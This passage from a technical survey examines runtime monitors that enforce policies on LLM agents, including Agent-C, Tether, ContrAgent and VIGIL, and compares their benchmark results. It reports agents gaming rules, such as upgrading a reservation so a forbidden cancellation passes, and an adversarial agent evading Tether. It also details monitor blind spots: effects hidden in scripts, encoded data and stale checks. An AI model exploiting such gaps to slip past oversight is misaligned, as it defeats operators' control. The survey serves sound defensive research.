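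The advantage may also be smaller than it appears from a single run. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

A separate test measured the log's contribution. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations on the 50 airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations and raised the share of tasks completed without one from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. Checking the log took negligible time. Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and Opus cost $0.80 per airline task instead of $0.32.

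One unmonitored run shows how an agent can make a forbidden action permissible. The airline allows customers to cancel business-class reservations. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and the agent upgraded one to business class and then cancelled both. The benchmark gave the run full credit. A rule that checks the cabin class just before cancellation would have accepted the upgraded reservation, so the policy also needs a rule about upgrades made to allow a cancellation.

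### Searching the log or keeping a summary

A monitor whose rules apply to the full log can either reread the log for every decision or update a summary after each event. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rereads the log. Its rules come from the documentation of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. *VIGIL* turns the log into a list of facts and each rule into a formula, then uses a solver to check whether the facts contradict the formula. If they do, the solver identifies the event responsible.

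Rules can require two events to concern the same value. In one example, software for a self-driving car estimates the camera's movement from video and uses the estimate to find moving objects. One program must validate the estimate before another program uses it. The agent validated only the final output. A monitor that checked only for a validation step would have accepted the run, but VIGIL found that no earlier event had validated that estimate.

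Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule and 80 did not. VIGIL caught 69 of the violations and wrongly flagged 8 of the compliant runs. A language-model judge that read the whole log caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5. AgentSpec caught 34 and wrongly flagged 12. Progent, which restricts individual tool calls, caught 40 and wrongly flagged 47. VIGIL's solver took 0.27 seconds per run, or 4.38 seconds including translating the documentation into rules. Because the runs were recordings, the test measured detection but not how agents would respond to a block.

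*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) takes the second approach with a system called ContrAgent. Its state consists of the event history, named values such as the caller's identity, and counters. As in the refund example, blocked calls don't change the counters. After each event, the monitor keeps only the part of each rule that it still has to check, so the time per decision doesn't grow with the log.

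The ContrAgent evaluation uses SOPBench, which gives agents written procedures from seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The procedures allow some tasks but not others. The table shows averages with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks per area.

| Measure | No procedure | Procedure in the prompt | Language-model judge | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks completed | 91% | 64% | 24% | 90% |
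| Forbidden tasks blocked | 32% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Median time added per task | – | 0.905 s | 1.34 s | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt alone blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, SOPBench suits this kind of monitor because it supplies each procedure as a structured set of conditions, which leaves little room for error when translating the procedure for the monitor.

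Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, and it added 0.16 milliseconds per call in a comparison on GPT-4o. For this test, they took the legitimate recipients and targets partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which a company would not have for a new request.

### What the log leaves out

**A log of tool calls can miss changes made by others.** Rule B requires the order's current status to be "delivered", but the log contains only the status at the agent's last lookup. Soteria's rule about flown flights has the same weakness. It requires some earlier check on the same flights to have returned "true", so a check from before departure still satisfies it after the plane has left. A time limit, as in Dogwood's `formerly within`, restricts how old the check can be, but the fact can still change after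 the check. If an employee issues a refund through another system, the monitor's total for rule C is also too low.

In their rules for τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues included the 37 that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that need facts from the database. To enforce rule B reliably, the monitor has to query the database itself.

**Effects inside a script.** One violation VIGIL missed involved a script called `secure_archive.py`. The policy required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The script wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original, but the log recorded only that the agent had run the script. VIGIL treats anything missing from the log as not having happened, and Li and colleagues acknowledge it can't observe what a script does internally. If the refund agent could run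 a script that issued ten refunds, a monitor that logged only the agent's own calls would record a single event with no amount.

Tiffany and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their Toolathlon tests by denying every agent, including the unrestricted one, the tool that runs Python code. A handful of tasks would otherwise have used it. They say monitors of this kind work best with narrow tools, whose arguments show what a call will do.

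ContrAgent recognizes untrusted data by looking for the same value in an earlier tool output. This works if the agent copies an email address exactly or adds text around it, but it can miss an address that the agent has encoded or spelled out in words.

Rules over past tool calls can also lose track of confidential data as it is copied between files. The command-line agent described by Sistla and colleagues copied a confidential inventory into a report and then uploaded the report. A rule can forbid uploading a file that the agent has copied the inventory into, but the agent could instead copy the inventory into a draft, the draft into a summary and the summary into the report. A rule that names every step needs a condition for each one, and AgentCore allows three temporal operators per policy, so the rule cannot cover a long enough chain. A monitor that labels a file as confidential whenever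 confidential data enters it needs only one label per file, however long the chain.

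## When must the monitor look beyond the agent's own calls?

Rule B depends on whether an order has arrived, which a log of the agent's tool calls doesn't record. The log also doesn't record what a script does when the agent runs it. Agent-C, a monitor built by Kamath and colleagues, queries the application's data before each call to get missing facts. Tether, which Sistla and colleagues developed mainly at Google DeepMind, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and observes what the command does.

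### Rules that query the application's data

Agent-C's main type of rule has the form *before(call, condition, earlier call, requirement)*. It means that whenever the agent makes the call and the condition holds, some earlier call must meet the requirement. The requirement can refer to the arguments of both calls, the output of the earlier one, and the application's data just before the new call. The shop could write rules A and B together as:

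```
before(
  issue_refund(order_id=o, amount=x), True,
  f:verify_identity(customer=.*),
  output(f) != "Error: user not found" &&
  state(order_status(o)) == "delivered"
)
```

`True` applies the rule to every refund, and `f` names the earlier identity check. `state(order_status(o))` runs a function that looks up the order's current status. With a similar function for the order's owner, the rule could also require that the order belongs to the verified customer.

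The tools' developers write these functions, which may read the data but not change it. The shop in τ-bench has eleven, and some do more than look up a value. For example, one determines whether items are exchangeable by comparing the numbers of distinct old and new items. That part of the policy is ordinary code, and Agent-C relies on its result without checking it.

Agent-C's language can also require one call to follow another, or restrict the arguments of every call to a tool. Each type of rule concerns one call or a pair of calls, and none adds up amounts over the whole session. To enforce rule C, the shop would need a function that gets the session's refund total from the payment system.

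### What the solver checks

When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C runs the functions that the tool's rules need and adds the call and the functions' results to the trace. It then translates the rules and the trace into formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Because the formulas fix the events so far and leave later ones open, Z3 checks whether the session could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule.

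At step 4 of the refund session, the trace contains a successful identity check and a proposed refund on order 2, whose status is "processed". The rule requires the status to be "delivered" at the moment of the refund. No later event can change what the status was at that moment, so the formulas contradict each other and Agent-C rejects the call. By step 6 the status is "delivered", and the same refund satisfies rules A and B.

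A rule that requires a later call, such as a notification after each refund, is not yet satisfied when the refund happens. If the agent tries to finish without notifying the customer, Agent-C ends the session with an error. Its proof of compliance covers only sessions that end without an error.

Agent-C's solver allows a call if the constraints could still be met later, even when that depends on events the agent doesn't control. For example, if every refund requires a notification and notifications need a manager's approval, Agent-C allows the refund because the manager might approve the notification later. A shield would block the refund until the manager had approved the notification.

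Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds that the formulas are consistent, so it rejects the call if the solver reaches its two-minute time limit without an answer.

### Regenerating a rejected call

Most monitors described so far refuse a forbidden call and tell the agent why. Agent-C first has the model write the call again, before the tool receives anything.

How Agent-C does this depends on the model. With an open-weight model, it can control generation directly. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments, one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes only that argument and the model tries again. If the solver rejects the complete call, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and lowers the chance that the model repeats the violation.

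Providers of closed models don't supply the probabilities needed for this, so Agent-C discards the whole call and resends the full prompt. With either kind of model, it stops after a fixed number of attempts and adds an error message to the conversation so that the model can change its approach.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Neither method allowed any violations, but the agent completed more tasks with partial deletion. On retail tasks, it completed 42.1% with partial deletion and 36.5% with full regeneration, and it generated 40% fewer output tokens per step with partial deletion. On airline tasks, the completion rates were 39.3% and 36.7%.

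In one retail task, a customer gave an order number and asked for an exchange. The model first tried to open the order, but Agent-C rejected the call because the customer had not identified himself. On its next turn, the model looked him up by name and zip code, and it later completed the exchange.

### Agent-C on τ-bench

The main test used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with a language model playing the customer. In the table, "compliant" is the percentage of runs that broke no rule, and "completed" is the percentage that also completed the task. DynaGuard is a language-model judge that receives the policy in English. AgentSpec is the rule-based monitor that Soteria and VIGIL were also compared with.

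| Agent and monitor | Retail: compliant | Retail: completed | Airline: compliant | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no monitor | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, no monitor | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, no monitor | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
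| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Kamath and colleagues added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Without a monitor, Sonnet broke a rule in about 45 tasks, only 8 of which were ordinary retail tasks. It carried out the harmful request in 29% of the adversarial retail tasks. With Agent-C, no agent carried out a harmful request in any task.

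According to the paper's abstract, average task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Weighting the table's two sets by their number of tasks gives lower averages, which rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Either way, success rose by about three to five points. Some of this gain may come from the scoring, which counts a run as a failure if it completes the task but breaks a rule.

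AgentSpec and DynaGuard ran only with three sizes of Qwen3. Averaged over those models and all task types, compliance was 37.8% without a monitor, 73.8% with DynaGuard and 82.3% with AgentSpec. In one run, AgentSpec required the customer to identify herself but then let the agent request another customer's order. Its rules can't refer to the shop's data, so it couldn't check who owned the order. Agent-C blocked this request because one of its state functions returns an order's owner. However, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C.

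Agent-C's 100% score measures compliance with the formal rules as written. Agent-C executes only calls that satisfy those rules, so a lower score would mean the program had a bug. The score doesn't measure whether the rules express the English policy correctly. For instance, τ-bench requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes an order. To make this checkable, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records that the customer agreed. The formal rule requires a call to this tool but doesn't check what the customer wrote, so an agent that recorded an agreement the customer never gave would still count as compliant.

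Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the data. This is reasonable in τ-bench, where changes come from the agent's tools. In a real shop, couriers and employees also update orders, so an order's status can change between the agent's query and the refund.

The checks and repeated attempts take time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a monitor.

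### Labels that follow the data

A state query works if the relevant fact is stored somewhere, as the order's status is. An ordinary file system doesn't record whether a report contains text from a confidential inventory, so a monitor that needs this fact has to track it as the data moves.

Tether does this with sensitivity labels. In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, the levels are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, in increasing order. A separate label records whether the data is trusted. The user sets the initial labels with file-name patterns, and any file that matches no pattern starts as public and trusted. The agent has a label too, for the data that has entered its conversation. The monitor updates the labels after each action:

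| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| Copy a file | The destination gets the source's label |
| Combine several files | The destination gets the highest label among the sources |
| Read a file into the conversation | The agent's label rises to the file's label if that is higher |
| Write text from the conversation to a file | The file's label rises to the agent's label if that is higher |
| Delete a file | Its label returns to the lowest level |
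| Upload a file or send a message | No change |

(For copied and combined files, a higher label on the destination folder takes precedence.)

The table applies these updates to the three commands of Sistla and colleagues' command-line agent. The inventory is labeled Sensitive, and the agent may upload only public files to the outside website.

| Command | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
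|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Public | allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The same rule covers longer chains of copies, because the label follows the inventory through every intermediate file. A status file copied from a public template is public, so the agent can upload it. If the agent overwrites the report with a public file, the report's label changes back to public, because the report no longer contains the inventory.

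The agent's label is less flexible because none of Tether's actions can lower it. Once the agent has displayed the inventory, its label stays Sensitive. The full policy compares the higher of the agent's and the file's labels with the destination's limit, so it blocks uploads to outside websites for the rest of the session, even of public files that the agent never changed. The monitor has to be this strict because it can't determine which parts of the conversation influence the agent's next command. Sistla and colleagues say that an action for lowering labels would be easy to add, but their policy didn't need one.

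### Running the command in a disposable copy

To update the labels, Tether has to determine what a command does. A copy command names both files, but "run `report.py`" doesn't show which files the script will open. Tether therefore runs the command on a trial basis and decides afterwards whether to keep the results.

1. Tether starts the command in a temporary layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes it makes go into a scratch directory.
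2. It records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a network.
3. A local proxy holds every outgoing network request. Nobody can take back a request once it has left the computer, so Tether checks the actions up to that point before sending or dropping it.
4. It infers actions from the system calls. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a copy. If the program read several files, Tether treats it as a combination. If the program prints its output, Tether assumes that the agent has read the files, because the output goes into the conversation.
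5. The monitor checks the actions against the policy. If it permits all of them, Tether applies the changes to the real files and keeps the new labels. Otherwise it discards the changes.

A Python script that copies the inventory makes much the same system calls as an ordinary copy command, so Tether gives the report the same label in either case. Tether would also have observed the write and the deletion inside `secure_archive.py`, the script whose effects were missing from VIGIL's log.

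System calls show that a program read one file and later wrote another, but not whether any of the first file's contents ended up in the second. To be safe, Tether treats the second file as if it contains data from the first. This sometimes blocks a harmless command, but wrongly assuming that nothing was copied could let confidential data leak.

Early versions of the inference had gaps. In a test by Sistla and colleagues, an adversarial agent got past the monitor in 40% of its attempts. After they fixed the causes, the rate fell to 0% in the third version. The test covered ten tasks and only actions that Tether is designed to model.

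Trial runs work for files because the computer can throw away the changes. A refund happens on the payment company's server, so Tether could hold the request but not do a trial run of it. Tether's actions also don't include amounts, and its state has no counters, so it can't currently enforce rule C. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding counters in future work.

### Tether's results

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. In the harmful runs, the agent had a harmful side task besides its main task. They also tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands before they run. They tested it with its default rules and then with Tether's policy, including the settings for each task.

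| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Legitimate runs blocked: MonitoringBenchHonest | Legitimate runs blocked: LinuxArena | Legitimate runs blocked: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, Tether's rules | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

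Tether's 74 false positives had three causes:

- In 50 runs, the agent edited a protected file, such as the list of user accounts, although the task hadn't asked for it. Some of these edits were part of installing software.
- In 7 runs, the agent contacted a website that the task's settings didn't list.
- In 17 runs, a command such as a text search over the whole disk opened confidential files. Tether assumed that the agent had read them and blocked its later actions.

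Sistla and colleagues consider the first 57 blocks correct, because those runs broke the written policy. Asking the user for permission could resolve many of them. The other 17, about 1% of legitimate runs, are harder to avoid because they result from relying on system calls.

Even a low false-positive rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with Tether's error rates would block that run and about 46 legitimate ones, so about 98% of its blocks would be false positives.

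Giving Auto Mode the written policy reduced its false positives but increased the number of harmful runs it missed from 29 to 37. According to Sistla and colleagues, Auto Mode was inconsistent about requests to websites outside the permitted list, and its verdict on the same run could change when they repeated the test. With either set of rules, it failed to detect harmful actions inside scripts, because the command line didn't show them.

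The comparison therefore mixes two differences. Tether applied its rules mechanically, and it also had the system calls, which Auto Mode did not. Auto Mode's misses inside scripts follow from not having those calls, and any judge that received only the command line would have the same problem. Its inconsistent decisions about websites are better evidence against using a language model for this job. Testing Auto Mode with the actions and labels Tether had inferred would separate the two effects.

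### Which runs the test left out

The 344 harmful runs include only those that Sistla and colleagues call "in scope", meaning that Tether could model everything the agent did. They excluded runs they couldn't replay, such as those that depended on an outside service they couldn't imitate. They also excluded runs in which the agent started background processes or used a database, because Tether doesn't track data through either.

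Other runs were out of scope because the harm depended on the content of the agent's actions. If an agent makes a harmful change to code in a file it is allowed to edit, the system calls look the same as those for a useful change. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena require a judgement about content, which no monitor of this kind can make. A language-model judge might catch some of them, so comparing it with Tether only on in-scope runs favours Tether.

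Tether can detect that an agent is using a database or starting a background process, even though it can't follow the data. A stricter policy could block these actions or ask the user. By Sistla and colleagues' count, this would intercept another 36.3% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% of those in LinuxArena. They don't report how many legitimate runs it would stop, but the number could be large, since software engineers routinely use databases.

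The policy may also fit these benchmarks better than new tasks. Sistla and colleagues developed it with a language model that proposed rules, tested them on benchmark runs and revised them until they no longer blocked too many legitimate runs. They don't mention setting aside any runs for a final test. The rules were the same for every task, but the labels and the lists of permitted files and websites came from each task's description. A company would have to prepare similar settings for its own tasks.

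### Putting the check inside the tool

Agent-C queries the shop's database from outside, but the refund tool could do the same check itself. It would look up the order and return an error unless the status is "delivered". For rule C, the database could keep the session's total and update it only if the new total stays within the limit:

```
UPDATE sessions
SET refunded = refunded + 350
WHERE session_id = 17
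  AND refunded + 350 <= 500;
```

If the update changes no row, the tool rejects the refund. The database does the comparison and the addition in one operation, so two simultaneous refunds can't both use the same remaining allowance. For rule A, the identity tool could store a "verified" entry in the same row, and the refund tool could require it.

This arrangement has two advantages over a separate monitor. The tool uses the shop's own records, so there is no second copy of the state that could differ from them. The check also applies to every program and employee that uses the tool, which helps meet Anderson's requirement that nobody can bypass the check.

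However, the shop may not control the tool. A payment company's refund service is unlikely to add a $500 session limit for one of its thousands of customers. The shop could write its own tool that checks the limit before calling the service, but this works only if the agent has no other access to the service. A command line is even harder to restrict this way, because it gives the agent access to many programs.

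A tool may also lack information about the agent's task. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarize the issues in one engineering project but has a password that opens many. The database accepts a request for any of them because it checks what the password allows, not what the agent's task is. The shop's refund tool has a similar problem if it receives an order number without the session in which the customer proved her identity.

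Checks inside separate tools can't follow data from one tool to another. If an agent looks up a customer's address and then emails it to someone, neither the database nor the email tool has the information to detect the leak, unless a label travels with the data or another component observes both calls.

Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda put the check in a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy can block a call or hold it until a person approves it, for instance when an agent wants to install new software after working hours. It can also narrow a database query before the database receives it and remove confidential records or fields from the answer before the agent sees it. If the proxy removes a customer's address, for example, the agent can't email it to anyone. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and the rules for a particular agent can only reduce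 it.

They tested a simplified version in 3,621 trials, using four models and imitations of two business applications, Jira and ServiceNow. In the main comparison, protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action took effect, in 0.2% of trials, down from 57.6%. The agents fulfilled 60.9% of requests, down from 79.1%, but the share of trials in which they did useful, permitted work without revealing anything protected rose by about 22 percentage points.

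The test didn't include rules about running totals or the order of events, so it provides no evidence about rules like A and C. Millstone and colleagues note that such rules need a trustworthy record of past events, which a proxy would have to keep besides having access to the tools.

Removing data from tool responses also doesn't prevent an agent from inferring it. In four trials, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected value that the agent had never received but had inferred from information it was allowed to have. The proxy doesn't check the final answer, which goes to the user without passing through a tool.

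## What if the state is hidden, out of date or wrongly recorded?

Agent-C's guarantee holds only if no other process changes the shop's data, and Tether's holds only if Tether can model everything a command does. A working shop often breaks such assumptions. In the refund example, the state model can fail in four ways:

- **The monitor can't observe the fact.** The courier's system is down, so the monitor can't find out whether order 2 has arrived.
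- **The fact changes after the check.** The monitor looks up the status and finds "delivered". Before the payment goes out, the courier reports that it left the parcel at the wrong address, and the shop changes the status back to "in transit".
- **The record is wrong.** The payment company pays out $100, but its confirmation gets lost, so the monitor's total stays at $0.
- **The model has no entry for the event.** The customer's bank has already reversed the original card payment. The rules don't mention such reversals, so the monitor allows a refund and the customer gets the money twice.

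### Keeping every possible state

A monitor that can't observe the state directly can keep the set of all states that fit what it has observed. Suppose an order's status was "processed" yesterday and the monitor has received no updates since. The status could now be "processed", "in transit" or "delivered", so the monitor stores all three. After each event, it replaces every state in the set with the states that the event could lead to, then removes those that contradict the latest observation. For example, a message that the parcel has left the warehouse removes "processed". The monitor allows an action only if it is permissible in every remaining state. If refunds are permissible only after delivery, the monitor blocks a refund until "delivered" is the only state left.

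A shield also has to make sure that the agent will later have an action that is safe in every state it could then be in. Suppose the water tank's gauge has failed, the valve has been closed for a while, and the level could be either 1 litre or 99. The controller must open the valve at 1 litre but must not open it at 99. It could handle either level if the level were known, but no action is safe for both. The shield therefore allows an action only if every set of possible states that could result still leaves a safe way to continue.

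Carr, Junges and colleagues built shields of this kind for learning agents (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, 2022). Like the tank's shield, these shields need a model that includes every possible transition. The model does not need probabilities, and extra transitions only make the shields more restrictive. But if the agent must also reach a goal, the model can't contain extra transitions, because the shield might then allow an action that leaves the agent with only a nonexistent route to the goal.

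The shields were tested on six grid tasks. In one, a rover gets only noisy readings of its position and battery. In another, the agent must escape from a faster robot that it can see only at close range. The table shows the number of violations across 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. Each episode has at most one violation. In the last two rows, the shield was fully active only for the first 1,000 episodes.

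| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Some agents received the set of possible states as an extra input but had no shield. They often learned faster but still made unsafe choices, because an unshielded agent has to take a bad action to learn that it is bad.

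In the escape task, the shield blocked even moves that had only a tiny chance of causing a collision. Unshielded agents made those moves and rarely collided, so the shield hardly improved the score. The agent could also use a turn to scan the whole grid, which reduced the set of possible states. In one run, the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent scanned instead.

For the refund agent, a database lookup serves the same purpose as a scan. If the courier's system stays down, no lookup can narrow the set of possible states, and the monitor blocks the refund indefinitely. Carr and colleagues note that a shield designed only to avoid violations may block every action. Their shield also keeps the agent out of dead ends, but only if these can be identified from the model in advance.

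### Combining uncertain judgements

A monitor that tracks only a set of possible states treats an order that has almost certainly arrived the same as one that probably hasn't. One that also has probabilities can distinguish the two cases. Solko-Breslin and colleagues designed a monitor for facts that come from fallible tools, such as a classifier that estimates whether a file contains personal data.

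The simplest way to use such estimates is to apply a threshold to each one, but this can miss a large combined risk. In one of their examples, an agent is about to send an outside service a text based on two messages, which have a 45% and a 25% chance of containing confidential information. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor treats both as not confidential. Yet the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

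Another example has several steps. An agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to another company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The merged file is sensitive if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive. The worst case follows in two steps:

1. Two things can't both happen more often than the rarer one happens, so the chance that A is sensitive and the redaction fails is at most 10%.
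2. The chance that at least one of two things happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the total risk is at most 10% + 20% = 30%.

If the three facts were independent, the first step would give 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the total would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. A company that blocks files with a risk of 30% or more would block this one under the worst-case calculation but send it if it assumed independence.

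Assuming that a tool's failures are independent can seriously understate the risk. A redaction tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so if it fails 10% of the time, running it twice leaves the risk near 10%, not the 1% that independence would imply.

For longer runs, the monitor records how each fact depends on earlier ones and searches for the combination of probabilities that gives the highest risk. An exact search must consider every combination of true and false facts, and there are more than a million combinations for just 20 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs. It may overestimate the worst-case risk but never underestimates it.

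They tested this on recorded runs of shell commands, with a risk limit of 50%. The new method blocked every run whose worst-case risk was above the limit and no others, taking 0.22 seconds on average. Separate thresholds and a simulation that assumed independence each caught only 70% of the risky runs. When they made the files' sensitivity strongly correlated and lowered the limit to 20%, assuming independence overestimated the risk instead, and only 61% of the resulting blocks were correct, compared with 98% for the new method.

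These results are weaker than they look because the researchers generated the probabilities at random and defined a risky run by the same worst-case figure that their method approximates. The test therefore shows that the approximation is accurate on small examples (at most 12 facts and rules), but it doesn't measure how many leaks the method would prevent.

Errors also add up over a run, as do the risks that a probabilistic shield permits. If each of 50 checks independently has a 1% chance of wrongly approving a forbidden action, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the checks aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 1%, if they all fail together, to 50%. For 100 checks, the upper limit is 100%, which is useless. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 100% in this way on long runs. They also assume that attackers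 can't raise the tools' error rates, which is doubtful if a classifier has to read text that an attacker wrote.

### When the fact changes after the check

Programmers call the second failure a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, one call reads something and a later call relies on it not having changed. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work found the same problem common in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent planning a click and making it.

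Language models lengthen the gap between calls because they need time to process one result before making the next call. Lilienthal and Hong measured an average gap of 1.7 seconds between the two calls in a chat application, which fell to 0.07 seconds when they combined the calls into one tool. Their other remedies were less effective. An automatic detector based on tool descriptions found at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences, and rewriting the user's request only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

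Even a shorter gap between checking a fact and acting on it leaves time for the fact to change. To prevent this, the system has to keep the fact from changing until the action is done, or check it in the same operation that carries out the action.

**Locks** keep other programs from changing the fact until the action is complete. Without them, simultaneous actions can together break a limit that each would stay within alone, like the three transfers in the Dogwood example. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, ran 256 competing transfers with room for only 50. When the check and the transfer were separate steps, about 80 went through. Their system, MasuGate, allowed exactly 50.

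MasuGate locks only the totals that a rule reads or an action changes. One lock for the whole system would be equally safe, but unrelated transfers would have to wait for each other. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86 transfers per second, compared with 53 for the single lock. Without the extra 10 milliseconds, the single lock was slightly faster.

**Reservations** suit longer waits, such as for a manager's approval. Suppose the session total is $400 and a $100 refund is waiting for approval. The monitor can set the $100 aside at once, treat the total as $500, and release the money if the manager refuses. If it instead rechecks the total after the approval, another refund may have used up the allowance. In Peng and Wu's scripted tests, which used no language model, this happened to every waiting transfer because another transfer was competing for the same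 budget. With reservations, every approved transfer went through.

**Version checks** detect changes instead of preventing them. Each record has a number that increases with every edit, and the write goes ahead only if the number is the same as when the agent read the record. But this also blocks the refund if an employee has only added a note to the order. The alternative is to recheck the rule's condition as part of the write, so the database makes the change only if the status is still "delivered".

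In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. They introduced either a harmful or a harmless change between the check and the write.

| Method | Unsafe writes, of all attempts | Blocks after harmless changes | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
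| One version number for the whole system | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version number for each record | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Rule's condition rechecked in the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

(In a serializable transaction, the database itself detects conflicting changes and makes one of the programs start again.)

The 45.5% figure is a worst case. When changes arrived at random times, a separate check just before the write let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes. An attacker who can choose when to make a change might cause unsafe writes much more often than random timing does.

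A clear explanation also makes agents less likely to retry an unsafe write. After a harmful change, agents told only that the version had changed tried the unsafe write again 48% of the time, compared with 1.6% for agents told which condition had failed and what the current value was. The check still has to block any repeated attempts.

### Approvals kept in another system

Even a perfect check of the order record can miss a withdrawn approval. If a manager approves a refund and then withdraws the approval, nothing in the order changes, so a version check passes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with agents that fixed software and then published it. Checking only the software's version let through all twelve releases whose approval had been withdrawn, while a system that also checked the approval as part of the release blocked them all. After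 eleven of the twelve refusals, the agent instead published to a test site, which the instructions named as a fallback and for which it had separate approval.

Checking each fact separately can also allow an action that should be blocked. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. A check for a live approval passes because of the first approval, and a check for an approval of the current version passes because of the second, yet no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval that meets all the conditions at the moment of the action. If a different service keeps the approvals, it can issue a short-lived, single-use permit for the action.

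A payment company's server can't take part in the shop's database transaction, so the shop has to set a cutoff for stopping a refund. In *AID-Guard* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' actions, the cutoff is when the system records the request for sending. Withdrawing authorization before then stops the request, while withdrawing it later blocks only future requests.

### When the record is wrong

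A monitor that relies on a false record will apply its rules to the wrong state. Zheng and colleagues found one source of false records in the version check itself. In one variant, the agent stated in its proposal which version it had read, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, misreported the version number in 44% of its proposals. If a harmful change happened to move the record to the number the model gave, the check passed. When the surrounding software recorded the version instead, no unsafe writes got through.

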